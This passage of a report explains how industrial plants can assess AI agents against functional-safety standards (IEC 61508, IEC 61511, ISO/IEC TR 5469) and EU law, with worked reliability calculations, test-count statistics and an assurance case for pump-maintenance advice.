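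Many small operators have more basic security problems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports on attacks that hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. These operators would gain more from fixing those problems than from testing an AI agent against prompt injection.

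The expected savings may also be too small to pay for the safeguards. If a waterworks spends $60,000 a year on maintenance, the 15 percent saving in the agencies' generator example would be worth $9,000, enough for perhaps a few weeks of a specialist's time. A chip factory that saves millions could spread the cost of the same safeguards across hundreds of machines.

Outside help could reduce the cost. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations to the US government, including better funding for operators with few resources. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a US Energy Department platform where utilities and their suppliers can upload AI models and measure how well they withstand attacks. A small utility can use the platform instead of building its own test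 laboratory, but it would still have to check the agent's permissions and data connections at its own site.

A small plant can also get much of the protection by giving the agent less to do. It could export one file of pump readings a day, give the agent no login to the control or purchasing systems, and have a technician enter any work order by hand. The technician would keep doing a monthly vibration check with a handheld meter, which tests the sensor and keeps the technician in practice. If this is too much work, the plant can rely on its fixed alarms and regular inspections instead, since the agencies advise owners to consider established methods before AI.

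## Safety standards and European law

CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions, but they do not define "safety decision". Process engineers use a more exact term, "safety function", for an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a particular hazard arises, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure in a reactor exceeds a limit. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover the design and maintenance of these functions. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants.

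European law uses a broader test, so an agent can be outside every safety function and still count as a safety component.

### When a proposal becomes part of a safety function

Under both standards, engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause an accident and then decide how much protection it needs. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in five years, and the company accepts a burst vessel at most once in 10,000 years. The protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. The engineers expect an operator to respond correctly to the pressure alarm nine times out of ten, which gives a factor of 10. An automatic shutdown has to supply the remaining factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in 200 times the plant needs it.

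An agent is part of the protection if this calculation depends on it. If operators see alarms only after an agent has ranked them, the factor of 10 depends on the ranking, even though the agent only gives advice.

An agent can also weaken protection that it is not part of. A shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate of *λ* per year and technicians test the valve every *T* years, a valve that sticks stays stuck for half the interval on average. The probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the valve fails when the plant needs it, is then about

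PFD ≈ *λT* / 2

With *λ* = 0.01 and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.005, or one in 200. If an agent advises delaying the test and the interval becomes three years, the PFD rises to 0.015. An agent that changes setpoints can also make dangerous pressure rises more frequent.

| Situation | Expected time between burst vessels |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 10,000 years |
| Operators no longer respond because an agent ranked the alarm too low | 1,000 years |
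| The valve test moves from every year to every three years | 3,300 years |
| Setpoint changes cause two dangerous pressure rises a year | 1,000 years |

An engineer with thirty proposals to review might quickly approve postponing a valve test because it looks like a scheduling matter. The plant's software should therefore hold any proposal that affects a test interval, an alarm or a shutdown limit until the engineer responsible for the risk calculation has reviewed it.

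### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level corresponds to a range of probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that rarely have to act, and to a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
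| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown in the example meets SIL 2 with a yearly valve test and only SIL 1 with a test every three years.

Engineers calculate these figures mainly for random hardware failures, using records of how often similar valves and sensors have failed. Software does not wear out, but a design mistake in it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. For software, IEC 61508 therefore sets rules for how developers specify, review and test code instead, and these rules get stricter at higher levels.

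Language models fit these rules badly. With conventional software, a reviewer can find the line of code that closes a valve at 12 bar and check it against the specification, but nobody can find the part of a language model that stops it from recommending a late valve test. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

A plant can count an ordinary control system in its risk calculation, but IEC 61511 limits the credited risk reduction to a factor of 10 unless the plant builds the system to the standard. An agent in an ordinary control system could not replace the shutdown in the example, however well it performed, because the shutdown has to reduce risk by a factor of 200.

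### Guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Most industrial agents with direct control would belong in the second group, where a conventional shutdown system protects the plant from their mistakes. TR 5469 also covers AI outside a safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by making the plant need it more often.

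TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and good practice but no mandatory requirements, as Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains. A supplier's claim to comply with it is therefore not evidence that the supplier has passed any test.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements part matters most to plants. It was registered as a project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft normally needs at least one more vote before publication.

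IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010 and the second edition of IEC 61511 in 2016, before language-model agents existed. It has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, so a contract should name the edition it refers to.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

Nobody can review a language model line by line, so a plant operator might try to prove the model's reliability by testing alone. If an agent gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

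To claim with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below a limit *p*₀, the tester needs enough trials that an agent exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*₀)

For a limit of 1 percent, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. When *p*₀ is small, ln(1 − *p*₀) is close to −*p*₀, so the number of trials is roughly 3 / *p*₀.

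| Claim | Trials without a failure | Level that begins at this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | SIL 1 |
| Below 1% | 299 | SIL 2 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | SIL 3 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | SIL 4 |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does. A perfect score on all 141 AssetOpsBench tasks would show only, at the same confidence, that the failure rate on similar tasks is below about 2 percent.

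Real emergencies are far too rare to provide this many cases. If the pressure in the reactor rises dangerously once in five years, collecting 299 real cases would take about 1,500 years. An agent that acts continuously would need to run for about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure to demonstrate even the bottom of SIL 1.

Simulated cases are quick to produce but often less independent than they look. Suppose a tester makes 30 versions of each of ten past incidents by changing the wording and the numbers. If results within an incident have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19 independent ones. Passing all of them would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 15 percent, not 1 percent.

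The trials also have to represent the cases the agent will meet in the plant. Results from a test set full of obvious faults are weak evidence of how the agent will handle rare, confusing ones, which are more likely to cause an accident. If developers fix each failure and rerun the same tests, the repaired agent may have learned only to pass those tests, so they need fresh cases before they can make the claim.

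Testing is still useful. A hundred varied trials can expose a bad agent quickly, and a plant with other protection may need only a modest claim about the agent.

### When the evidence expires

Test results can become invalid even if nobody changes the agent. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer in 0.1 percent of ordinary cases and in 10 percent of cases that involve a raw material the plant did not use during testing. If that material later makes up a fifth of production, the overall rate rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.08 percent, about twenty times the rate measured in testing.

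A model update is harder to assess because its effects may appear anywhere. A new model can be better on average and still fail on a case that the old one handled. The plant can rerun its old tests to look for such failures, but they will miss any in cases they don't cover. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) warns that changing model versions makes it uncertain whether a certification is still valid. The study, of ten senior experts at four companies, concerns AI that helps write software for devices, but a plant faces the same problem when its supplier replaces the model behind an agent.

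Conventional controllers have this problem too, and engineers handle it with change control, in which they record each change, decide which tests it affects, and repeat those tests. For an agent, the record should include the model version, prompt, tools, stored memory and data connections, as well as the plant equipment. Engineers can usually tell which tests a new pump affects, but they have little basis for excluding any test when the language model changes.

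### What practitioners lack

Software companies have already run into this difficulty. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. They concern software engineering in industry, not plant operation.

Seven of the companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. Four companies were experimenting with more advanced agents but had not put them into production.

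One of these companies works under safety regulation and had built agents that assess risk. The agents broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements, which a person evaluated at the end. The company could not use the results for safety work because it had to document the limits of the agents' behaviour, and their output varied too much for that.

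Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this problem "qualification absence". The companies trusted human review, and one of them required two evaluators for each code review, but they had no automated method that could keep up as the agents produced more. Tests and code-analysis tools caught particular errors but could not show that the code did what its users intended.

One company that works with its own programming languages and hardware needed old model versions to stay available so that it could reproduce earlier results. An industrial plant has the same reason to require this in its contracts, since investigators may need to rerun an agent after an accident.

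The study can't show how common the problem is, because it relies on self-reports from participants recruited through professional networks that favoured people familiar with AI. Qualification may be even harder in plants, because an engineer may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, whereas a programmer can at least run the code. But a plant can give an agent a much narrower job than writing software.

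### Safety components in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. A plant's agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, and that product must undergo third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of certain infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The infrastructure rules cover a public waterworks but generally not a chip factory or a chemical plant.

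The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, optimization or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

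This definition has no exemption for agents whose proposals a person approves. The supplier has some control over the purpose test, because it writes the statement of intended purpose, but less over the failure test. A supplier that describes its agent as a scheduling assistant may still be selling a safety component if a wrong schedule could injure someone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count missed detections, false alarms and drift as failures. The danger from a failure has to be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count. The guidelines also cover AI that a supplier sells separately as an add-on or remote service, but only if it is intended as part of a regulated product. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that a plant buys separately and connects to 200 machines from different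 makers.

The Commission issued these drafts in May, before the definition changed, and they were still drafts in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Three uses

| Use | Role in functional safety | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on routine maintenance of a pump with a standby | None, if existing checks continue | Not high-risk |
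| Advice on whether a shutdown valve needs repair | Affects how reliable a safety function is | High-risk if the agent counts as part of the protected equipment |
| Automatic change of a boiler's setpoint | Can increase demands on the shutdown system | High-risk if a bad setpoint could endanger people or property |

**Routine maintenance.** If a bearing fails on a cooling-water pump and the standby takes over, the plant loses money but nobody is in danger. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* similarly excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because the tool does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. A pump that cools a dangerous reaction and has no standby could be treated differently, because the draft guidelines count detecting wear in parts whose failure may harm people as a safety function.

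Even when an agent is not high-risk, the plant must take measures to help its staff understand AI. The 2026 amendments clarify that it does not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

An agent that looks for wear in a shutdown valve protecting a pressure vessel probably meets the purpose test. EU law requires third-party assessment for most safety accessories for pressure equipment, so the agent is likely to meet the other condition too.

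The Commission's examples for electricity grids do not settle whether a supplier could avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the agent only advises. They include anomaly detection that supports decisions about shutdown procedures, but exclude anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. The same software could fit both descriptions. The Legal 500 article notes that a hiring tool can still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. Hiring tools fall under a different part of the Act, but this is a reason not to rely on an approval button.

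The draft guidelines discuss AI that optimizes combustion in household gas appliances. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Much the same reasoning applies to an agent that adjusts the setpoints of an industrial boiler. The plant's operator could argue that an independent shutdown system would stop any dangerous setpoint. The operator would need numbers to support that argument, because in the reactor example the expected time between burst vessels fell from 10,000 years to 1,000 even though the shutdown system kept working as designed.

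If the agent controls machinery instead, such as a packaging line, the EU's Machinery Regulation matters more. It replaces the current directive on January 20, 2027, according to AREA (2026), a refrigeration industry association. A plant that modifies a machine, including by software, can take on the manufacturer's duties under the regulation if the change creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. A plant that connects its own agent to a machine's controls should first check whether this applies.

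The Machinery Regulation also requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". This phrase clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed language model, or a fixed model whose stored notes change.

### Dates and oversight duties

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements and moved machinery out of the group of products to which they apply directly.

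| Where the agent is a safety component | Rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Pressure equipment, or equipment for explosive atmospheres | AI Act | August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements that the Commission has to add | AI requirements by August 2, 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready.

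Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems, including plants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the systems, and keep the logs for at least six months. The 2026 amendments delayed these duties but did not change their wording.

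Machinery law may end up without the AI Act's duty to appoint a trained overseer. The Commission has to carry the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law, but not Article 26, which contains that duty. The AI Act could therefore require a plant to appoint a trained overseer for an agent on a boiler but not for the same agent on a packaging line. Workplace safety law applies to both, and a sensible plant would appoint someone in either case.

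Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendments leave it unclear whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change. The exemption could discourage a plant from installing a safer model, since keeping the old one avoids the new requirements.

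Suppliers also lack most of the standards that would show them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that only one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has official recognition so far. It helps a supplier organize its work but doesn't set a method for showing that an agent's diagnoses are accurate enough. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, there are no recognized standards for AI in machinery yet, but the Machinery Regulation's basic safety requirements still apply.

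### An assurance case for pump advice

A plant can use an assurance case to explain why it considers an agent safe enough, without waiting for these standards. An assurance case links a specific claim to the evidence for it. The sketch below is for an agent that advises on bearings in 40 cooling-water pumps, each with a standby.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the agent's advice to monthly vibration checks does not increase the risk of injury |
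| Limits of use | These 40 pumps, bearing faults only, one model version, drafts only |
| Hazards | The agent misses a failing bearing, names the wrong pump, or proposes work that exposes people to pressure or heat |
| Safeguards | Monthly checks with a handheld meter, the fixed vibration alarm, a tag check at the pump, and a person who confirms isolation before work starts |
| Evidence | Replayed bearing failures, planted errors for reviewers, and attempts to make the agent's login change a setpoint or place an order |
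| Monitoring | Comparison of the agent's results with every handheld reading and every bearing that technicians remove |

Suppose the agent caught all 30 past bearing failures in the replay test. Its true miss rate is then below about 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the formula for clean trials. Suppose also that the monthly checks miss 5 percent of failing bearings and eight bearings start to fail each year.

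| Arrangement | Failing bearings missed per year |
|---|---|
| Monthly checks only | 0.4 |
| Agent only | up to 0.8 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | up to 0.04 |

The test results therefore support using the agent alongside the monthly checks, but not in place of them. If a manager later cancels the checks to save money, the claim no longer holds, even if the agent has worked perfectly until then. Writing down that the claim depends on the checks makes this harder to overlook.

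The figure for both methods is optimistic if some bearings fail too quickly for either to catch. It would also be wrong if technicians rushed the check on pumps the agent had marked as healthy, so they should take their readings before seeing its assessment.

Missed bearings are only one of the hazards. The replay test does not show whether technicians compare the tag on the pump with the work order, so the plant needs other evidence of this for the wrong-pump hazard, for instance from unannounced checks.

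The people who write an assurance case usually want the project to go ahead, so the plant should ask an engineer from outside the project to look for hazards they left out. The case should also state what would reopen it: a new model, prompt or tool, a change to the pumps, or a failing bearing that the handheld meter found and the agent missed.
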